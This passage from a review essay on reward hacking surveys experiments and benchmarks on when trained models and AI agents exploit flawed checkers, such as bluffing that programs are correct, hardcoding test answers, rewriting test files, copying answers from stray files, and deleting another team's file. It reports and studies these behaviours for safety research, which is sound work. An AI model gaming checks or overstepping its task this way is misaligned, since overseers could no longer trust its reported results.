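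One comparison closely matches the prediction that exploits increase as honest success falls under an unchanged scoring rule. A model whose proofs on the harder logic puzzles passed the checker 66 per cent of the time collapsed or nearly collapsed in all three runs at one payoff. The researchers then gave the same model initial training that rewarded only valid proofs, which raised the rate to 77 per cent. All three runs of the improved model stayed honest at the same payoff. The extra training also made the model more settled on puzzles where the bluffing answer was correct, so the higher success rate may not fully explain the difference.

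These success rates are not scarce by the standards of the animal experiments, yet models could still come to favour bluffing when honest attempts succeeded two times in three. They also didn't need a wider search to discover the bluff, because calling a program correct was one of the two answers available from the start. The experiment supports the claim that honest success has to compete with the exploit for reward, but it doesn't show whether scarcity helps a model find an exploit it has never produced.

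Low average reward was only part of the explanation. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker gave more as the model improved. On the easier logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent honest. All four lottery runs collapsed. The researchers describe this as a race in which the model's honest attempts have to become good enough before bluffing displaces them.

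Even runs just above the threshold became less honest at first. Half of the programs had no bug, so "correct" was the right answer for them. Training on these programs made the model more likely to answer "correct" for all programs, including those with bugs, until its answers on the bug-free programs had settled. In one run that used only programs with bugs, honesty rose from the beginning.

The same spillover limits how far a designer can raise pr/b. When the ratio was 3, two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct. They reported bugs that did not exist, even though this earned them no reward. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training.

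Bottman and Oblomkov propose rewarding checked honest answers generously at first, then cutting the reward once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, they cut the reward to a level at which pr/b was 0.92 for the original model, and three runs stayed at least 67 per cent honest. When they trained the original model at the lower reward from the start, it fell to between 4 and 15 per cent honest and had recovered to at most 47 per cent after 160 steps.

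## The view that the reward's flaw and the learner's ability matter more than the schedule

Bottman and Oblomkov's models started bluffing mostly when it brought more reward than honest work. This suggests a simpler explanation of exploits in general, which is that they arise when a reward has a flaw, the learner is able to use it, and using it brings the most reward. When and how often the reward arrives would then affect only how soon the learner finds the exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward.

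On this view, whether an agent learns an exploit depends on how much reward it can expect from the exploit compared with doing the task as intended. Critics of dense rewards and critics of sparse rewards are both describing special cases of this. Adding rewards gives a designer more chances to write a flawed one, while rare success lowers the reward an agent can expect from the intended task.

### When an exploit pays better

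Suppose an exploit fools the checker with probability q and then earns a reward of R. It beats honest work when

q × R > average reward for an honest attempt

A model might succeed in 20 per cent of honest attempts at a task, while it could succeed in 90 per cent of attempts to trick the checker. If either success gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.2 for honest attempts and 0.9 for the exploit.

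A designer who blames scarcity might add partial credit, so that a failed honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. Honest work then earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Partial credit shrinks the gap from 0.7 to 0.3, but the exploit still earns more reward. For honest work to earn more, the designer would have to repair the checker until the exploit works less than 60 per cent of the time, or train the model until it solves more than 80 per cent of tasks honestly. Partial credit does help a little, since without it the model would have to solve more than 90 per cent.

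Partial credit has a larger effect on speed. Under the basic learning rule for two actions, let x be the current probability of the exploit. Each update then widens the gap between the two preferences by an average of

2 × step size × x(1 − x) × (exploit's average reward − honest average reward)

This example assumes that the model initially tries the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, that the step size is 0.1, and that every update equals this average. Without partial credit, the exploit takes about 7,200 updates to reach half of all attempts, compared with about 16,900 with partial credit. Both models end up exploiting the checker, but if training stops after 10,000 updates, the model trained without partial credit uses the exploit in more than 99 per cent of attempts and the other in about one in 400. Every training run stops at some point, so a schedule that only delays an exploit can determine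 whether it ever becomes a problem.

The payoffs also change during training, so comparing them only at the start can mislead. For example, they changed when Bottman and Oblomkov's models got better at honest work.

### Which rewards an agent can exploit

Designers rarely reward exactly what they want. They write a *proxy reward*, such as the points in a boat race, to stand in for the *true reward*, which measures how well the agent does what they had in mind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an agent that improves its proxy reward could end up with less of the true one. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

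J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, with a separate reward for each room.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic alone over the other two rooms together |
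| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) over the kitchen alone (worth 3) |

A designer can therefore sometimes simplify a reward safely, but a small change in the rooms' values can make the same proxy unsafe.

These safe cases depend on a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose how often to clean each room, the first proxy in the table, which leaves out the kitchen, becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5 a day. Cleaning the attic on 40 per cent of days and the kitchen every day earns a lower proxy reward, 0.4, but a higher true reward, 1.4.

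Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can randomise freely, the only safe proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a plan at random and then stick to it. If the two rewards never rank two plans in opposite orders, some plan is best under both and another is worst under both. By mixing these two plans in different proportions, the agent can reach any score in between. Any third plan therefore matches one mixture on the true reward and one on the proxy. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the third plan by one reward and worse by the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the two mixtures must be the same for every plan, which means the two rewards rank all plans alike.

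The condition concerns only how the rewards rank policies, so it applies to dense and sparse rewards alike. Potential-based shaping does not change this ranking, so a sparse reward made dense this way is exactly as hackable as before. A single reward for passing a final test is also a proxy, and it is hackable if the test accepts wrong answers.

The result is much weaker as a prediction of hacking. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite order, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also say their definition is arguably too strict.

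Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking that depends on what an agent learns. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the earlier definition. By this standard, a robot that cleans only the attic is hacking its reward if it replaces a robot that cleaned two rooms, but not if nobody cleaned the house before.

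### Abler learners and the same flaw

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of how a learner's ability affects exploits. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and for the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest a hundred to ten thousand times the size of the smallest. The flaw stayed the same across these networks, so differences in the results came from the learner.

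Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a particular size, when the network switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed it slightly. Large networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The far more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars made no progress.

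Pan and colleagues also varied the agent's ability without changing the size of its network. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the network's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly unchanged. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the network better information about infections, and the true reward tended to fall slightly. In Riverraid, the true and proxy rewards rose together early in training, and then the true reward declined.

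In most of these cases, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated across individual attempts, especially early in training. A designer who checked this correlation might therefore have trusted the proxy.

The experiments support the claim that ability matters, but Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine doesn't show how often exploitation arises naturally. One of the five is also debatable. The insulin proxy rewarded low medical risk, which larger networks achieved. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment used more insulin and would have cost a poorer patient more. In another case, a proxy rewarded a Riverraid pilot for surviving without shooting, and larger networks generally earned more of both the proxy and the true reward. The experiments also varied ability while keeping each reward fixed, so they didn't compare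 dense and sparse rewards.

### Exploit rates in current language models

Most of the newer evidence comes from tests of finished language models as agents that can run programs and edit files. Three of these tests differ a good deal in what they count.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. It planted no shortcuts but, like many public tests, left the scoring scripts and other useful files within reach. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set 154 hard programming problems and let the agents see and edit the files that tested their solutions. It treated nine problems separately as ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models on 25 scenarios, in December 2026.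 *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the tracker's full range of results.

| Test | What counts as an exploit | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman's multi-step jobs | Taking answers from files outside the task, tampering with the scoring, skipping or faking steps, fooling the program that reads the output, fitting work to visible checks, disrupting the evaluation | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
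| EvilGenie's 145 clear problems | Writing test answers into the program, or changing the tests to make them easier | 0.7% (OpenAI's and Google's coding agents) to 2.1% (Anthropic's) |
| EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems | The same | 22.2% (Google's) to 44.4% (OpenAI's) |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, crossing a boundary | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

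The EvilGenie rows cover the 2025 versions of the three companies' own coding agents. Gabor and colleagues also tested a wider set of models, using one setup for all of them.

Small changes in the definition of an exploit can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's agent hardcoded answers in 2.1 per cent of the clear problems. In another 20.7 per cent, it wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, which might solve small cases properly and guess on large ones. They don't count these as exploits, but a stricter judge would, raising the agent's rate to about 23 per cent. Google's agent sometimes deleted the test script after passing the tests. This earned it no reward, so it was closer to a spurious behaviour than an exploit. Gabor and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to tidy up after itself.

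Gray Swan's definition is broader. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This was harmful, but it differs from tricking a checker into accepting unfinished work.

Thaman's repairs to the test environment come closest to isolating the effect of a flaw. The repaired version hid or protected files that the agents didn't need to see, varied the intermediate results, and checked each step more strictly. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The models and their training histories were the same in both versions, so a difference in schedule can't explain the drop.

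The steady success rate also suggests that the models didn't need most of these exploits. One task was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight commands if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two commands. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the task properly. A trained model can therefore use an exploit because it saves effort, even when honest work would succeed.

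The ambiguous programming problems fit the payoff condition better, because their tests reject some correct programs and an honest solution may earn no reward however good it is. All three agents hardcoded far more often on these problems. But there are only nine of them, so the rate of 44.4 per cent represents four problems.

The link with ability is less clear than in Pan and colleagues' simulations. In Thaman's tests, o3 completed 87.9 per cent of its tasks and used exploits in 11.8 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent and used none. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in exploits over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell as ability rose. They caution that abler models may have needed exploits less because the problems stayed the same, and might still use them on harder problems. Thaman's results fit this explanation, because every model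 used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, including the two Claude models that had previously used none.

The payoff condition allows for both patterns. Ability raises q, the chance that an exploit works, but it also raises the honest success rate. Extra ability may mostly help the learner exploit a flaw that is hard to find, as in some of the traffic simulations. But if the flaw is a file in plain view, even a weak model can use it, so extra ability mostly helps with honest work.

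### Models that share a base

Thaman's best comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial training on text, because a comparison between unrelated models can't separate the effect of reward training from their other differences. After that initial training, V3 learned mainly by imitating example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task and was far too large to be chance.

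R1-Zero and V3 share a base model but differ in all their later training, as Thaman acknowledges, so the result shows at most that a model trained mainly on reward exploits more than one trained mainly on examples. The comparison can't isolate the effect of scarce reward because, although R1-Zero was rewarded mainly for correct final answers, V3 is not a version of R1-Zero with denser reward.

Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At OpenAI, the rate rises from 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 11.8 per cent for o3, which had much more reward training. These comparisons are weaker evidence because Thaman could directly check training records only for the DeepSeek models.

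One could also compare stages of a single training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests four snapshots of o3, from early to late in a run of reward training without safety training. The researchers expected the model to become more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, and they cite earlier work in which its reasoning about graders increased over the same run. This setup holds the base model fixed, but it measures how the model responds to those beliefs, not how often it uses exploits. It also compares amounts of training, not schedules.

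### Why exploit rates cannot isolate the schedule

Even a perfectly measured exploit rate wouldn't show whether a schedule had caused it. Developers don't publish their full reward schedules, so an outsider can't sort the 20 models on Gray Swan's tracker by whether they learned from dense or sparse reward. The models also differ in ability, training data and safety training, any of which could hide a schedule's effect or be mistaken for it. If a company that uses sparse reward also trained its models heavily against cheating, their low exploit rate would make sparse reward look safer than it is.

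The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Gabor and colleagues compare their ambiguous problems with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which no honest solution can pass the tests. GPT-5's rate was about 44 per cent on the ambiguous problems, compared with close to zero on ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 4's was 33 per cent on the ambiguous problems and about 5 per cent on ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hardcode an answer that is valid but differs from their own than one that is wrong.

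Tests with easy shortcuts can give much higher figures. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1 per cent of runs. Prompts that stressed the need for valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks. Because the tasks also differed, the difference in rates should not be attributed to a change in training.

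How often a model cheats can also change with its surroundings, even when its training stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports that models also respond strongly to simple changes in a prompt, and describes such tests as noisy and easy to game.

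The figures also contain measurement error. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's estimate of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between models on the tracker mean little. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large for such errors to explain, but almost any part of the models' training could have caused it.

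To isolate a schedule's effect, a researcher would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same flawed checker, and change only when or how often the reward arrives. They would also have to measure exploits throughout training, because a single measurement at the end wouldn't show whether the schedule had prevented an exploit or only delayed it, as in the example with 10,000 updates.

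### What lists of exploits leave out

People often base arguments about schedules on famous cases, such as the circling bicycle and the burning boat. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues maintain a long public list of such cases, which is good evidence that many kinds of exploit are possible. The list can't show how common exploits are, because nobody counts the training runs that went well.

The same problem affects much larger collections. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, which it describes as unverified. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories and labelled 217 of them, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. This figure is a share of reports, whereas the exploit rates in Thaman's tests are shares of runs, so it would not change if users completed a million more tasks without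 trouble.

A list of exploits can even suggest a schedule effect where none exists. If 900 of 1,000 projects use dense reward, 100 use sparse reward, and 5 per cent of each group produce an exploit, a complete list would contain 45 cases with dense reward and 5 with sparse reward. A reader who saw only the list might conclude that dense reward is nine times as likely to produce an exploit.

Real lists are also incomplete in ways that probably favour some schedules over others. An agent that drives in circles to collect points is easier to notice and makes a better story than a program that passes a faulty test. Pan and colleagues' nine proxies are a much smaller sample, but they are more useful for estimating how often a flaw leads to harm, because the researchers also reported the four that caused none.

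## Whether reward creates exploits or amplifies what a model already does

Tests of finished models show how often they cheat, but not where the cheating came from. On one view, reward can teach a model any behaviour that scores well, so the schedule and the scoring rule determine what it learns. On the other, reward mostly makes a model do more of what it already did, so its earlier training determines which exploits appear, and the schedule affects little more than how quickly they appear.

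The standard learning rule partly supports both views. It can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so an exploit with a probability of zero never spreads. An exploit with a probability above zero should eventually spread if it earns more reward than honest work, but this can take a very large number of updates. In the earlier example without partial credit, an exploit that started at one attempt in 1,000 took about 7,200 updates to reach half of all attempts. Starting from one in 100, it would take about 770 updates, and from one in 10,000 about 71,600. After 10,000 updates, the exploit that started at one in 10,000 would be hardly more common than at the start.

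### One rare word at a time

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheap way to measure this wait. The company, which hosts training runs for AI models, planted an exploit of its own: a hidden bonus for using one arbitrary word. It trained a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. Most of the experiments asked for a short text that met requirements a program could check, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward was

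combined reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden bonus

The visible score measured how well the text met the requirements. The hidden bonus, which the prompt never mentioned, was 1 if the text contained the chosen word, and w set its weight.

For the rare-word experiment, Prime Intellect dropped the requirements and asked for a story about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word.

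| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100, still climbing) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

More common words took over sooner, and even "Tuesday" appeared in close to half of the stories by the end. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only slows an exploit and that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment can't support the second claim, because none of its words was very rare. At its starting frequency, "Tuesday" would appear in about 20 of the 12,800 stories in a run even if the model learned nothing. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would have about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a run.

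Chance could also account for some of the differences between words, because Prime Intellect gives one figure per word and mentions no repeat runs. All six starting frequencies match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, or five batches. If that was the sample, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three, so the true order of their frequencies could be different.

The model may have been slow to learn "Tuesday" partly because the word belongs in a different kind of story, as well as because it was rare. When "Tuesday" was rewarded, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. A test could better isolate the effect of rarity by using the same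 word throughout and varying only how often the model used it beforehand.

A prompt can apparently speed up an exploit too. In runs that rewarded "silver", the exploit appeared at step 41 instead of step 64 when the prompt said not to write about metals. In a model with three billion parameters, it appeared at step 53 instead of step 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the model more likely to produce related words, despite the "not". If so, a baseline frequency measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

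### Exploits that were slow to appear

By contrast, the non-profit research group EleutherAI struggled to get models to learn exploits when it wanted them to. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each matched to a checker with the corresponding flaw. Every problem contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and tried many variations. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

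In one such run, the gap between the flawed checkers' scores and a secure checker's scores grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstates the amount of exploitation, because part of it came from genuine attempts at the task that were faulty but passed weak tests.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models to imitate 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 per cent of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. The ability to find exploits therefore doesn't explain the difference.

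The researchers suspect that the same difference explains why Qwen learned exploits so slowly from reward. That would fit the view that reward amplifies what a model already does, but the evidence for the difference comes only from fine-tuning. Training both model families with the same reinforcement learning would test the explanation directly.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and tracked its exploit rate as it rose from two in about 10,000 attempts to 61 per cent. The early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5 per cent of 56 exploits, compared with 16.7 per cent of 192 at a later checkpoint. A developer who estimated the baseline exploit rate by searching for plans to cheat would therefore miss most of the early exploits.

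### Cheating examples before reward training

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Countdown-Code* that reward amplifies what a model already does. They changed a model's earlier training and kept the reward the same. The task is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and a second file checks it, but the model can rewrite both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, or by changing the target or making the checker approve everything. The researchers could always compute whether the model had solved the original puzzle, but they did not use this score in training.

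Only two of the eight models that went straight into reward training learned to exploit the checker, while the other six got better at the game. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the flawed checker, as developers commonly do, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2 per cent) that exploited it.

The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reward training, but most began to exploit the checker within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96 per cent of problems. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the same reward training, the model's exploit rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly. The reward schedule can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both runs.

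Earlier training may also have determined which exploit appeared. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to exploit from reward alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A few cheating examples can be enough to make a model exploit the checker, but their effect depends on the model. In a separate experiment, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the 2,000 examples were cheats. Llama 3.2 3B ended with an exploit rate of about 80 per cent in every case, and more cheats only made it start exploiting sooner. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples were cheats, and at 45 per cent or more with the two higher proportions. Llama 3.1 8B hardly exploited the checker, even after the original fine-tuning.

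These results also show that how often a model cheats before reward training is of limited use as a warning. Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever cheated at that stage, even when its examples had included cheats, so a quick count might have missed the danger, as with Staddon and Simmelhag's late-pecking pigeon.

### What a model learns before it exploits

Counting exploits can also miss what reward training adds. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, but the set of tests was incomplete and the test system had three known flaws. One let a program return an object that counted as equal to any answer.

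At intervals, the researchers showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the checker would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Other language models scored the replies. The model's scores passed a set threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting the checker's behaviour, and step 103 for describing ways to exploit it. Its own exploit rate did not reach a sustained 25 per cent until step 164.

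The scores helped to predict later exploit rates. Among checkpoints that exploited the checker less than 5 per cent of the time, those with high scores on all three questions reached 37 per cent after 20 more steps. Checkpoints that already exploited it 15 to 30 per cent of the time, but had low scores, reached only 25 per cent.

Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at about step 180 and switched the copy to a reward based on the complete tests. Its exploit rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its scores barely changed. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Behaviour that reward had taught the model earlier now worked like an existing habit, so after several rounds of training it is hard to tell whether reward creates exploits or amplifies what the model already does.

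The order of these steps doesn't prove that each one caused the next. Suppressing the model's internal patterns linked to the three abilities lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, which suggests the patterns play some part in exploitation. But it also reduced the number of honest, partly correct solutions, which passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete tests, so the patterns may also support other behavior. The study used only partial-credit rewards, so it's unclear whether a sparse reward would teach the same things in the same order.

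### Random rewards as free food

For a language model, the closest equivalent of giving a pigeon food regardless of what it does is a reward decided by chance. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

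| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models barely improved or got worse with random rewards, so the effect was not general.

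Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of the random reward. Probabilities of 0.1, 30 and 70 per cent all led to similar gains, but at different speeds. At 0.1 per cent, about 98 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain no reward and so cause no update.

An existing habit explains part of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of answers, and afterwards in more than 90 per cent. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without it 28.0 per cent. If these two rates had stayed the same, a rise from 65 to 90 per cent would have lifted overall accuracy from

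0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4 per cent

to

0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 = 57.6 per cent

That is a gain of 8 points out of 21.4, so something else must have improved as well.

A reward unrelated to behaviour has an expected update of zero, so researchers have looked for what gives these updates a direction. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change a probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, while one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, so clipping would favour what the model already tends to write.

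Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of the words and word fragments in their runs with the same model. They calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Turning clipping off often improved accuracy, and leaving it on sometimes lowered accuracy, so clipping can't be necessary for the gain. Clipping did make the model's answers less varied.

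Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards led the model to retrieve memorised answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues found something similar on a competition set from 2025, after the models' training data ended. The uninformative rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

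Chen and colleagues instead emphasise the model's strength. A model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. In their tests, a strong version of Llama improved more than a weaker Qwen model did. But the models behind this Llama version also showed signs of exposure to MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation.

The best test so far is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared two snapshots of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training on text and one from shortly after it moved on to more selective data. Both snapshots learned from the same responses and the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of responses, so the quality of the responses can't explain the difference between the snapshots. With responses from the later snapshot, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later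 one gained 13.7. The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so memorised test answers can't fully explain the gains.

The gains varied widely across runs and snapshots. The later snapshot gained only 4.5 points on average with the earlier snapshot's responses, but one run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent. A model that starts at 13.5 per cent has much more room to rise than to fall, so random drift alone could raise the average. Across 12 snapshots from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

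Some of the apparent learning may also come from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 per cent without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several such papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and official or standardised results.

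Later work has established that random rewards can produce large gains in some models but not all, and that neither clipping nor memorisation explains every case. The full mechanism is still unknown. The results support existing habits over accidental reward as the explanation, because the models' earlier training strongly affected the outcome.

Experiments with random reward provide much less evidence about exploits, because random reward does not favour exploits over other behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of their exploiting model to random reward, behaviour resembling exploits fell to between 4 and 7 per cent of attempts. The model's scores on the three questions also returned to about their original level.

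### Varying habit and schedule separately

To separate the two views, researchers need to vary a behaviour's baseline frequency and the reward schedule independently. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* for a desired behaviour, solving one competition maths problem. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to make the correct answer more or less likely, then trained each copy with a sparse reward for the answer or a dense reward that also covered steps towards it.

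| Success rate before reward training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (answer suppressed) | 0% | 0% |
| 3.9% (model unchanged) | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| 26.6% (answer made more likely) | 85.9% | 86.7% |

The reward schedule strongly affected the unchanged model but had almost no effect on the other two. Under dense reward, the model with the suppressed answer did learn some of the intermediate steps.

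In another task, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. With sparse reward, a model that initially produced it 3.5 per cent of the time reached 99.9 per cent, while one that started at 0.5 per cent reached only 10 per cent. With a dense reward for getting closer to the quotation, the second model reached nearly 50 per cent. Prime Intellect's "ocean" also started at about 0.5 per cent but became dominant within 44 steps, so the starting frequency that sparse reward needs must depend on the model, the behaviour and the training settings.

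These findings don't carry over directly to exploits. The dense rewards guided models towards the behaviour the researchers were measuring, whereas partial credit for honest work usually guides them away from a trick such as rewriting a checker. Dense reward might therefore make a rare exploit less likely to spread, even though it helped a rare correct answer spread.

An experiment could combine this design with the one in *Countdown-Code*. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one model to use the same exploit in, for example, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of attempts, while keeping their honest success rates equal. They would then train each copy with the same flawed checker under three schedules: reward only for passing the checker, the same reward plus credit for honest progress, and reward for a random half of passing attempts. The exploit would earn the same reward under the first two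 schedules. A further run with half the usual reward for every pass would show whether any effect of the third schedule came from irregular reward or from lower average reward.

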